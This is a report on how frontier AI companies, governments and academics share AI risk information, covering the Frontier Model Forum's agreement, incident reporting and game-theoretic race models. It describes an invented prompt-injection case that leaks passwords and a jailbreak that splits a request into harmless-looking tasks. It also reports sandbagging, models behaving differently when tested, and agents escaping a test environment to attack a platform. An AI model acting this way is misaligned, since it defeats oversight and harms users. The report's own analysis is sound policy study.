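# Sharing knowledge about AI risks between competing companies, academics and the public: benefits and limits

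## What is known about AI risk, who knows it and how it travels

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The risks of these models include helping people with biological weapons or hacking, and acting outside their operators' control. Most of the direct evidence about these risks comes from the companies' own work building and testing the models. Legislators, academics and ordinary users need some of that evidence too, and since 2023 companies and governments have set up several ways to share it: private exchanges between rivals, tests by outsiders, published reports and legal duties to report accidents. People disagree about how much good these have done, partly because "sharing" covers quite different activities and few people who call for more of it say how they would judge whether it worked.

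### Five kinds of knowledge and their holders

Test results come from evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave. A developer runs many evaluations before release and keeps the full results, including failed runs and scores for versions it never sold. Government institutes hold a smaller share. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, reviewed what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with giving a government non-public information, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Academics can run their own tests, but mostly on models the public can already use.

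Knowledge of observed failures is more scattered. When a model misbehaves in training, the evidence is in the company's logs; after release, users may notice before the developer does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes a study of models given extra training to sound warm. The training made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so a tester who looked only at the scores would have missed the change. Nobody has a full count of failures in use. Press coverage is one substitute, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats it as an early-warning signal and an incomplete measure of harm, since journalists' attention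 varies a good deal between themes and over time.

Each company learns a lot about the outsiders who attack it but little about those who attack other companies. A typical attack is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards. Academics also find jailbreaks, because anyone with access to a model can try. Researchers have got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

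Safety methods, meaning techniques for training, filtering and monitoring models, are probably the most widely known of the five, because both academics and companies work on them. Outsiders often don't know which methods a given company uses or how well they work on its strongest systems. For instance, researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular developer did this, because companies usually limit what they reveal about their data.

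Internal forecasts are the hardest information to obtain. They cover what a developer expects its next model to do, how soon, and what it plans to use the model for. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. Readers outside the company could not inspect the internal work behind such a judgement.

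The same fact can be both risk information, which is knowledge of how a system could cause harm, and capability information, which is knowledge of what the system can do. For example, if testers find that a model can break into banking software, a rival who hears about the risk also learns what the model can do and may adjust its own plans. This overlap causes much of the difficulty discussed in later sections.

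Even full disclosure by every company would leave some of outsiders' questions about AI risk unanswered, because nobody knows the answers. Developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and researchers often cannot trace why it produced a particular output. Models can also perform worse in tests than they would elsewhere, a behavior called sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments.

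### Why the gap is wide

The rest of the gap between what developers and outsiders know comes from cost, secrecy and unreleased systems. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A university therefore cannot train its own copy to check a developer's claims. Companies also keep their training records private, including what data they used and what went wrong. They may have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but the same secrecy can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Leading companies also work with internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public.

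That last difference may grow. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought companies would hold back a large model and sell cheaper models derived from it, partly for fear of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Others said that the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting push against secrecy. The sample is too small for the proportions to be reliable, but the reasons on both sides are plausible.

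Companies' internal use of AI systems matters to outsiders because it shapes what they release later. It also escapes a check that public products get, since companies often make real improvements once customers and critics can see a problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the resulting position of regulators as circular, because they need to know which internal systems exist and how companies use them before they can oversee them, but only oversight powers could compel companies to disclose this.

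Legislators can require reports without knowing in advance what the reports will contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers disclose what their internally deployed models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply, and who is in charge of the decisions. Developers could publish some of this and put the rest in the private periodic reports required by new rules such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Most of these rules are very recent, so it is uncertain how useful they will be. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also help because more researchers can study them closely.

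### One flaw, four channels

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the non-profit through which six large AI companies exchange safety and security information. In May 2026 it published the brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* because it believes people use the three terms in the title interchangeably and design bad institutions as a result. The first three columns below follow the brief's definitions. Public disclosure is not an FMF category, but academics and the public depend on it more than on the other three.

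| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When | Continuing, usually ahead of any harm | After a defined event, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies an incident | When the holder chooses or the law requires |
| Direction | Both ways | From company to authority | Depends on the case | Outward, to everyone |
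| Purpose | Joint learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair | Letting anyone check, or take precautions |
| Basis | Usually voluntary | Usually a legal duty | Operational need | Either |

In an invented example, testers at a company find that a line of text hidden in a web page makes its AI assistant send the user's saved passwords to a stranger. Nobody has exploited this yet. The company describes the trick to its competitors under a sharing agreement. One of them tries it, finds that its own assistant has the same weakness, and writes back with a filter that stops most versions of the attack. This kind of exchange, called information sharing, depends heavily on trust because the first company has told its rivals about a weakness in its product.

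Six weeks later, before the first company has finished installing the filter, thieves use the trick on a hospital's staff. As incident response, engineers switch off the assistant's access to stored passwords, warn the hospital and bring in outside investigators. The company's lawyers conclude that the theft meets the legal definition of a reportable incident and notify the regulator before the deadline. Notifying the regulator does not repair anything, and the notice may never reach another developer with the same weakness. Once the fix is in place, the company publishes an account of what happened. Hospitals elsewhere can then look for signs of the same kind of theft, and academics can test whether the fix works, but thieves who had not heard of the trick can also try it on products that still lack the filter.

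In the six weeks before the theft, the flaw was what safety engineers call a precursor, a warning sign without an accident. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wants voluntary channels to handle most precursors and near-misses. It argues that broad legal duties would bury serious reports under trivial ones. It also fears that companies would share less if taking part in a sharing forum triggered a duty to report. Both arguments are plausible, but the FMF's members would have to do the reporting, and a narrow definition spares them work and embarrassment. In slides of the same title for a workshop two days later, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

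Australia may set different reporting rules. After OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website, a government review recommended that ministers consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what the developer intended) as well as cyber incidents. It also recommended exploring protections to support near-miss reporting, which would partly address the FMF's worry. The government accepted the recommendations in November 2026. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), however, its announcement of new legislation left open what an authority may do with the information companies hand over.

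The FMF's definition of information sharing includes researchers, governments and civil society, but its own exchange has so far run only among the six member companies. The statement that "the industry shares safety information" therefore does not necessarily mean that any of it reaches academics or the public.

### What would count as better understanding

People can share a lot of information about AI risks without anyone understanding the risks better. Four tests are useful for checking whether an exchange has improved understanding, and a given exchange may pass one and fail the others.

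Sharing knowledge about risks may make beliefs more accurate. In the invented case, the second company thought its assistant was safe and learned from the message that it wasn't. On larger questions, such as how soon a model will be able to do some dangerous task, no one can check whether beliefs have become more accurate until the forecast date arrives or an experiment settles the question.

Sharing knowledge may help people find exactly where they disagree. Two people who have argued for years about whether AI assistants are safe might discover that they accept the same figures on attacks and differ only on whether filters will keep up with attackers. That question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change the mind of at least one of them. Finding it is progress even if neither has changed their mind yet, because they now know what evidence to look for.

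Facts may become known to more people. This is the easiest test to measure and perhaps the weakest, because people can receive a fact and do nothing with it. They can also use it to cause harm. An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm. The password trick was an information hazard until every company had installed the filter.

Shared information may change decisions, such as when a company delays a release or a legislature amends a bill. It is hard to show that the information caused the change, and that the new decision was better than the old one. The Frontier Model Forum reports in a brief that its first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". If this is true, the sharing did change decisions for the better, but the brief gives no example, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

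Agreement alone does not show that people have learned something. People can agree because they are tired of arguing, defer to the most senior person in the room, or have all relied on the same faulty instrument. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. If six companies ran the same evaluation on models that recognised it, they might well all wrongly agree that their models were safe. People can also learn from discovering a disagreement, as when two researchers who thought they agreed look at the same data together and find that they do not.

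Existing measurements mostly fall short of all four tests. Wang and colleagues gave all 16 companies in their study the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. They found public evidence that the forum passed on information about risks for only 43.8% of the companies, and evidence of sharing with other companies for 56.3%. Because the scores rest on what companies published, they leave out anything shared only in private. The point for joining a forum also doesn't show whether a company learned anything there.

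### From the 2023 commitments to the disputes of 2026

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. According to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, they agreed to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards. The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether they did. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), they also promised to share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and in March 2025 the six companies signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities.

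For some time this drew little public argument. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 12 September Amodei cited the incident in an essay that called on the industry to slow the pace of development, starting by giving independent evaluators employee-like access inside each company. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him the same day. Three days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would reportedly be modelled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers.

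Talk of slowing down together raised questions under competition law, which forbids many agreements between rivals. By 21 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) faced a suit alleging that they had coordinated a slowdown at their paying customers' expense (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). In late October the plaintiffs were still resisting SpaceXAI's attempt to move its part of the case to private arbitration (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). On 29 September, six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which provides that they "will meet regularly" to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety, in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, suggested that this clause might work as a permission under antitrust law,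 but that is a guess about one sentence in a document without legal force. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking its contributors whether this kind of safety cooperation needs special protection.

In November ten AI companies and six governments backed a wider declaration, the "Paris call", whose signatories agree to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China were among those that had not signed, and that nobody has yet explained how the signatories will enforce it. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation announced a further set of principles in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). They came out of a meeting that King Charles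 convened in September and confidential discussions since then.

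## Why rival companies share or withhold what they know

In the invented case of the password trick, a company told its competitors about a weakness in its own product and received a filter in return. A real company might keep quiet, because it could lose customers by warning others and its competitors don't have to share anything in return. Economists and philosophers have studied such choices with simple mathematical models. In a well-known one, teams that know more about each other's capabilities may take more risks. The incentives to share information about risks are different, and even a company that cares only about profit can gain from revealing a flaw.

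### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

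A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much ability counts. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever the others do, but when µ is small, a team can overtake a better one by dropping its precautions.

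In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival, so it gains εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

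If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, written Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It gains nothing by doing this if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, its payoff from losing. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e. When each team knows only its own capability x, more capable teams choose more safety. In the table, K stands for en − e + 1, and safety levels are capped at 1.

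| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no information) | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Own capability (private information) | x/K | 1 − nµ/((n+1)K) if µ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability (public information) | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) |

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and e is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. With no information, both choose complete safety, and A wins without risk. If each team knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and B chooses 0.6, so A wins with a 25 percent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, A lowers its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead over B, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. If A chose a higher level, such as 0.5, B could overtake it by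 choosing a level just under 0.2. B would do so because it considers defeat as bad as a disaster and therefore prefers even a small chance of success.

Public information can sometimes reduce the risk. If A had 1.8 and B 0.4, A would choose a safety level of 0.9 under private information and run a 10 percent risk. With both numbers public, A would see that B could not catch up and would choose complete safety. But A's lead is large enough for this in only a quarter of all possible pairs. Averaged over every pair, the chance of disaster rises from 0 with no information to 33 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information".

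### Which assumptions carry the result

The curse is easy to overstate, because in the safest case teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Frontier developers now measure their own models constantly. Their real choice lies between private and public information, and there the formulas give no general answer, as these average chances of disaster show:

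| Setting | No information | Private | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Public information is safer than private information when teams are less hostile to each other and differ less in ability. With five teams, which is closer to the number of frontier developers, the risk is high in every case and information hardly changes it.

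The race model also leaves out luck, since the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. A state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate m, which they call decisiveness. By their formula, a state with a lead of 0.3 wins 95 percent of the time when m is 10 but only 65 percent of the time when m is 2. When m is low, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only a little, so states are more careful.

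When capabilities are published, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, but states that turn out to be close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their simulation, the ranking changed when m, the measure of decisiveness, reached 6. Even in very decisive races, the difference may be small. For the values they simulated, the 2013 formulas, which describe a race without luck, give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is public or private.

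It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI companies is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in novel research and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. It would therefore be high for a company that expects its next model to follow predictably from more computing power, and low for one waiting for a discovery. The same company may well be in both positions on different projects.

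Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate each effect with historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting of mass production. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented the rush. By contrast, when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind and sped up its satellite programme. The paper uses these cases as illustrations, so they don't show which effect is more common.

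People may also react less calmly to bad news than they do in the models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two players raced over an uncertain number of rounds. Unsafe moves gave a higher immediate payoff and faster progress, but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe moves. If company boards react the same way, telling a trailing company how far behind it is won't calm the race, though a short game with modest stakes is weak evidence about boards.

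Finally, *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that each team in the 2013 model chooses only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does. The paper instead studies companies that can stop. When the risk is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If companies cannot see clearly whether their rivals have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out longer than it would like. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms both pause when their technology is slightly beyond what is safe, but race when it is far beyond. Reviewing such models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan notes that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. So it can be useful to know what a rival is doing, even if it is dangerous to know how capable the rival is.

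### Sharing the know-how itself

In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but do not become more capable themselves. Gan considers what happens if every company immediately publishes its capability findings, so that all work from the same knowledge. No company can then get ahead by going faster, and each company's research makes every company's models more dangerous, so each company bears the full risk it creates. In Gan's main scenario, three competing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance, and full publication slows them to the same pace.

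These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the rivalry to make companies choose the assumed speed. The result also depends on publication being complete and instant. Gan accepts that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals. Partial publication could be worse than full publication or full secrecy, because it would narrow the gap between companies while each could still win by keeping the last step secret.

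A leader could also share what it knows in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No outside authority has to enforce the pact, since each side loses by leaving. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the laggard is neither too far behind the leader nor too close.

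### When it pays to reveal a flaw

A warning about a flaw helps the rival that receives it avoid an accident, and it can also benefit the sender. Suppose a company called North discovers the password trick and suspects that the assistant made by its competitor, South, has the same weakness. Telling South would cost North $3 million, because the message would save South some research, reveal how North's product works and give South's salespeople something to mention to customers. It would also cut the chance of a serious theft from South's customers from 10 percent to 2 percent.

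A theft at South would also hurt North, because customers would lose trust in all AI assistants and legislators might tighten the rules. If the theft would cost North $50 million, a warning that lowers the chance of it by 8 percentage points saves North $4 million on average, which is more than the $3 million cost of giving the warning. North should then warn South even if it gets nothing back and does not care about South's customers. If the theft would cost North only $25 million, the warning saves it $2 million on average, so North keeps quiet. In general, a company gains by warning a rival when the fall in the chance of an accident, multiplied by the company's own loss from that accident, is greater than the cost of the warning.

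This argument depends mostly on the shared loss, which may not exist. Customers who leave South might go to North, and North could then even profit from the theft. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which the risk falls only on developers that ignore safety. If risk worked that way here, North would have no selfish reason to warn anyone.

The payoffs change when both companies have a warning to give. Suppose North and South have each found a different flaw that affects both products, and that receiving a warning is worth $5 million. Sending one still costs $3 million and, with the smaller industry-wide loss, saves the sender $2 million. The table gives the payoffs in millions of dollars, with North's first.

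| | South warns | South keeps quiet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North warns | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| North keeps quiet | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

North is $1 million better off keeping quiet whatever South does, and the same is true of South. Both therefore keep quiet and gain nothing, although each would gain $4 million if both shared their warnings. Benefiting from others' contributions without making one's own is called free-riding. If the industry-wide loss is the larger figure of $50 million, the problem disappears, because each warning then saves its sender more than it costs.

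Repeated exchanges also encourage sharing. If South stops sending warnings after North withholds one, North gains $1 million now but loses $4 million in every later exchange. On these figures, sharing can last if the chance of another exchange is above 20 percent. However, South has to notice that North withheld something, and an unreported flaw may leave no trace.

A company may also wait for another to give a warning, even when it would gain from giving one itself. Suppose North and South both know of a flaw that affects a third company, East. One warning is enough. It is worth $4 million to each of them and costs the sender $3 million, so each would rather warn East than see nobody do it, but would prefer that the other did. If they cannot coordinate and both reason in the same way, the equilibrium is for each to send the warning with a probability of one quarter. East then gets no warning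 56 percent of the time, or 65 percent if three companies know of the flaw. A sharing agreement, such as the one between the Frontier Model Forum's members, could prevent this if it made the company that found the flaw responsible for reporting it. Legal risk can still discourage companies from giving warnings. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from sharing even if the fear is unfounded.

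### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out what makes cooperation likely in situations of this kind. All three worked at OpenAI. By cooperation they mean that a company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety while its rivals do the same, but their reasoning also fits the exchange of warnings. A company should cooperate if

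p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the probability that the other company cooperates. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it alone cooperates, c if only the other does, and d if neither does. In the table above, these are 4, −1, 5 and 0 for North.

The five conditions follow from the formula. Cooperation becomes more attractive when a company trusts the other more (higher p), gains more from mutual cooperation (higher a), loses less if the other lets it down (higher b), gains less from exploiting the other (lower c) and suffers more if both fail to cooperate (lower d). For example, suppose a sharing forum excludes members who only take, and exclusion costs North $2 million. The value of exploiting South then falls from 5 to 3. North should now warn South if it thinks South is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Without the threat of exclusion, North should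 not have warned South however much it trusted South.

More trust can sometimes discourage companies from sharing what they know. In the case of East, the more confident North is that South will send the warning, the less reason North has to send one. Askell and colleagues mention this exception, which they call an anti-coordination game. It suggests that even companies on good terms need to decide who must do what.

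They also list weaknesses in their analysis. Real companies cooperate to different degrees, may neglect safety without meaning to, and often cannot tell whether a rival is keeping its word. This last problem is particularly serious for flaw-sharing, because a company breaks its word by not disclosing a flaw, which rivals would struggle to notice. The analysis also assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first, which does not exist in every market. And if one company could suddenly leap far ahead, it would have little reason to fear retaliation in later rounds.

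The conditions also give only the direction of each effect, not its size. Nobody has measured how much a frontier developer loses when it reveals a flaw or when a rival has an accident. Experience in other industries is mixed. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally rate the American nuclear industry's inspection and sharing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, above Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemicals industry. One likely reason is that a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can impose penalties. If so, trust between competitors may depend on an outside authority.

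### Which kinds of openness help

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the race model, concludes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Openness lets outsiders help, and he suggests that they may help more with safety than with performance, because developers get plenty of feedback on how capable their system is and can more easily deceive themselves about how safe it is.

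Bostrom's proviso is hard to meet when a description of a flaw also shows what a system can do. Another objection is that people take more risks when they feel better protected. An invented change to the race model shows how this could happen. Two teams with µ = 1, e = 1 and no information face a 50 percent chance of disaster. If both receive a technique that prevents one in five disasters, whatever other precautions they take, the risk would fall to 40 percent if they behaved as before. But cutting corners is now less dangerous, so both teams cut more and the risk rises to 60 percent. If the technique instead reduces the speed lost to precautions by a fifth, the teams take more of them and the risk falls to 37.5 percent. The example is artificial, but it suggests that shared methods are most useful if they reduce how much precautions slow teams down.

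Bostrom is more worried about sharing algorithms and code. If everyone has them, more developers will be close behind the leader, which may then be unable to pause. He gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to build once the rest of the system is finished. A developer that waits for it, or uses a measure that makes its system run a hundred times slower, may lose its lead to a less careful developer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, supports part of this worry. In it, a laggard that is not very capable, or a competitor that is only moderately hostile, avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, and shared code makes it easier to catch up.

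In Gan's model, by contrast, companies slow down when they share everything. The main question is whether a company could still gain a lead by keeping a last discovery to itself. Bostrom expects it could, and companies' current secrecy about their internal models makes this more plausible than Gan's ideal case. Bostrom also thought early openness might do little harm, because the information would have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous. That argument has weakened as companies have got closer to automating their own research.

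Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people reasonably fear leaving the most powerful AI to a few developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Bostrom recognises that openness about capabilities would help governments and citizens prepare, but might also intensify the race. He leaves open whether developers should disclose their capabilities to everyone or only to selected audiences.

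He has fewer doubts about openness on goals and governance, because companies that expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. For the same reason he favours joint research ventures and companies holding shares in each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model to study a related idea, that developers promise to share extremely large profits. In the model, such measures reduce enmity (e). With two teams, µ = 2 and public information, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 percent, more than making capabilities secret would. But companies that own parts of each other also have less reason to compete on price or to expose each other's failures.

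## The threat-sharing agreement among frontier AI companies

In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), signed an agreement to tell each other about certain dangers in their AI systems. The FMF calls it the first of its kind. Most public information about it comes from the FMF's own two short announcements, an issue brief and its director's testimony to Congress. The agreement is meant to solve the problem of North and South, the invented companies that would both gain from exchanging warnings but might each keep quiet.

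### What members may share, and for what purposes

Experts and lawyers from the member companies worked with the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) for about a year to settle the agreement's scope and legal protections, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025). Sharing is voluntary and covers three categories of information. The last column of the table is an inference about what a competitor could learn.

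| Category | What it covers | The FMF's examples | What a rival might also learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | How the sender's safeguards work |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Where the sender's defences are thin |
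| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, acting autonomously | How good the sender's models are |

Capabilities of concern are the most delicate category of information to share, because in the race models, companies sometimes cut back on safety when they learned they were close to their rivals. The FMF has not said whether members exchange test scores or only general warnings, or whether they do so before a model's release.

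The Frontier Model Forum, in its brief of May 2026, lists nine permitted uses of a shared warning, all tied to safety or security. A recipient may use the warning to detect attackers, test its own models, look for the same weakness in its systems, strengthen its safeguards, improve its monitoring, prepare for incidents, do safety research or write internal policies. It may also use the warning in training, for instance by generating artificial examples that teach a model to refuse a certain kind of request.

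These limits are harder to enforce than to write. An engineer who learns from a warning that a rival's model can carry out a long hacking operation can't forget it when planning their own company's next model. A company could separate the people who receive warnings from its product teams. But the FMF wants to connect the people who build the technical fixes, and they probably work closely with those who train the models.

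The FMF also says that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Confidentiality matters because the law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that shared a trade secret with five competitors without requiring them to keep it confidential could lose that protection. The FMF has not explained who at each company may read a warning, or what happens to a member that misuses one.

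### One warning from sender to recipient

Suppose North and South are both members, and a tester at North finds that the company's model will write a working attack on a hospital's network if the user splits the request into twelve harmless-looking programming tasks. The FMF has not published its procedure, so the following steps are a guess that fits its stated rules.

North's staff check that the agreement covers the flaw. It does, because the flaw is a jailbreak and the result is a serious cyberattack. A prompt that only made the model insult customers would probably not qualify. The staff then decide how much to send. South needs the twelve tasks and an explanation of why the safeguards missed them, but it doesn't need to know how North trained the model or built its filter, so North's lawyers take that out. The lawyers may also take out how well the attack code worked, since this would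 tell South how good North's model is at programming, although South's safety staff would probably like to know it.

South tries the tasks on its own two models, and the trick works on one of them. South may add the tasks to its tests, train the vulnerable model to refuse similar requests, and search its logs for customers who have already tried the trick. It may not use the tasks to improve its programming product. North would benefit from hearing which fix worked, but nothing the FMF has published requires South to reply.

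South also has to decide how urgent the warning is. In November 2026 the FMF published a draft scale for this, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale gives a jailbreak four marks from 0 to 3, for how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find. North's jailbreak might get 3, 1, 2 and 1. The first mark matters most. A 0 would mean that attackers could do just as well with other tools, so the jailbreak would not count as serious however easy it was to find. The same jailbreak can therefore get a lower mark in a few years, when other tools have improved.

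A common scale should help recipients, because companies have so far used their own. Anthropic published a similar draft in July. But the FMF's draft covers only cyberattacks, and the FMF advises against relying on it during the comment period, which ends on 21 December.

### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported that its members had shared information in all three categories. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The most tangible results the FMF has named are the guidance and test datasets it used the agreement to develop for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that have both legitimate and harmful uses. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next, and to distribute some tools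 that are too sensitive to publish.

All of this is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The FMF has not released the agreement's text or the number of warnings. Its statements are consistent with a single company sending nearly all the warnings, or with members revealing dangerous capabilities only after announcing them publicly. There is also no public sign of a penalty for withholding information. Before the agreement, the FMF tested briefings on jailbreaks and threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. Those trials showed that briefings could reach the right people, but they did not show that companies would share secret information.

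The FMF could publish more without helping attackers, such as how many warnings led a recipient to find the same flaw in its own models and how long the fixes took. Those figures would be more useful than the number of messages, which members could raise by sending trivial ones.

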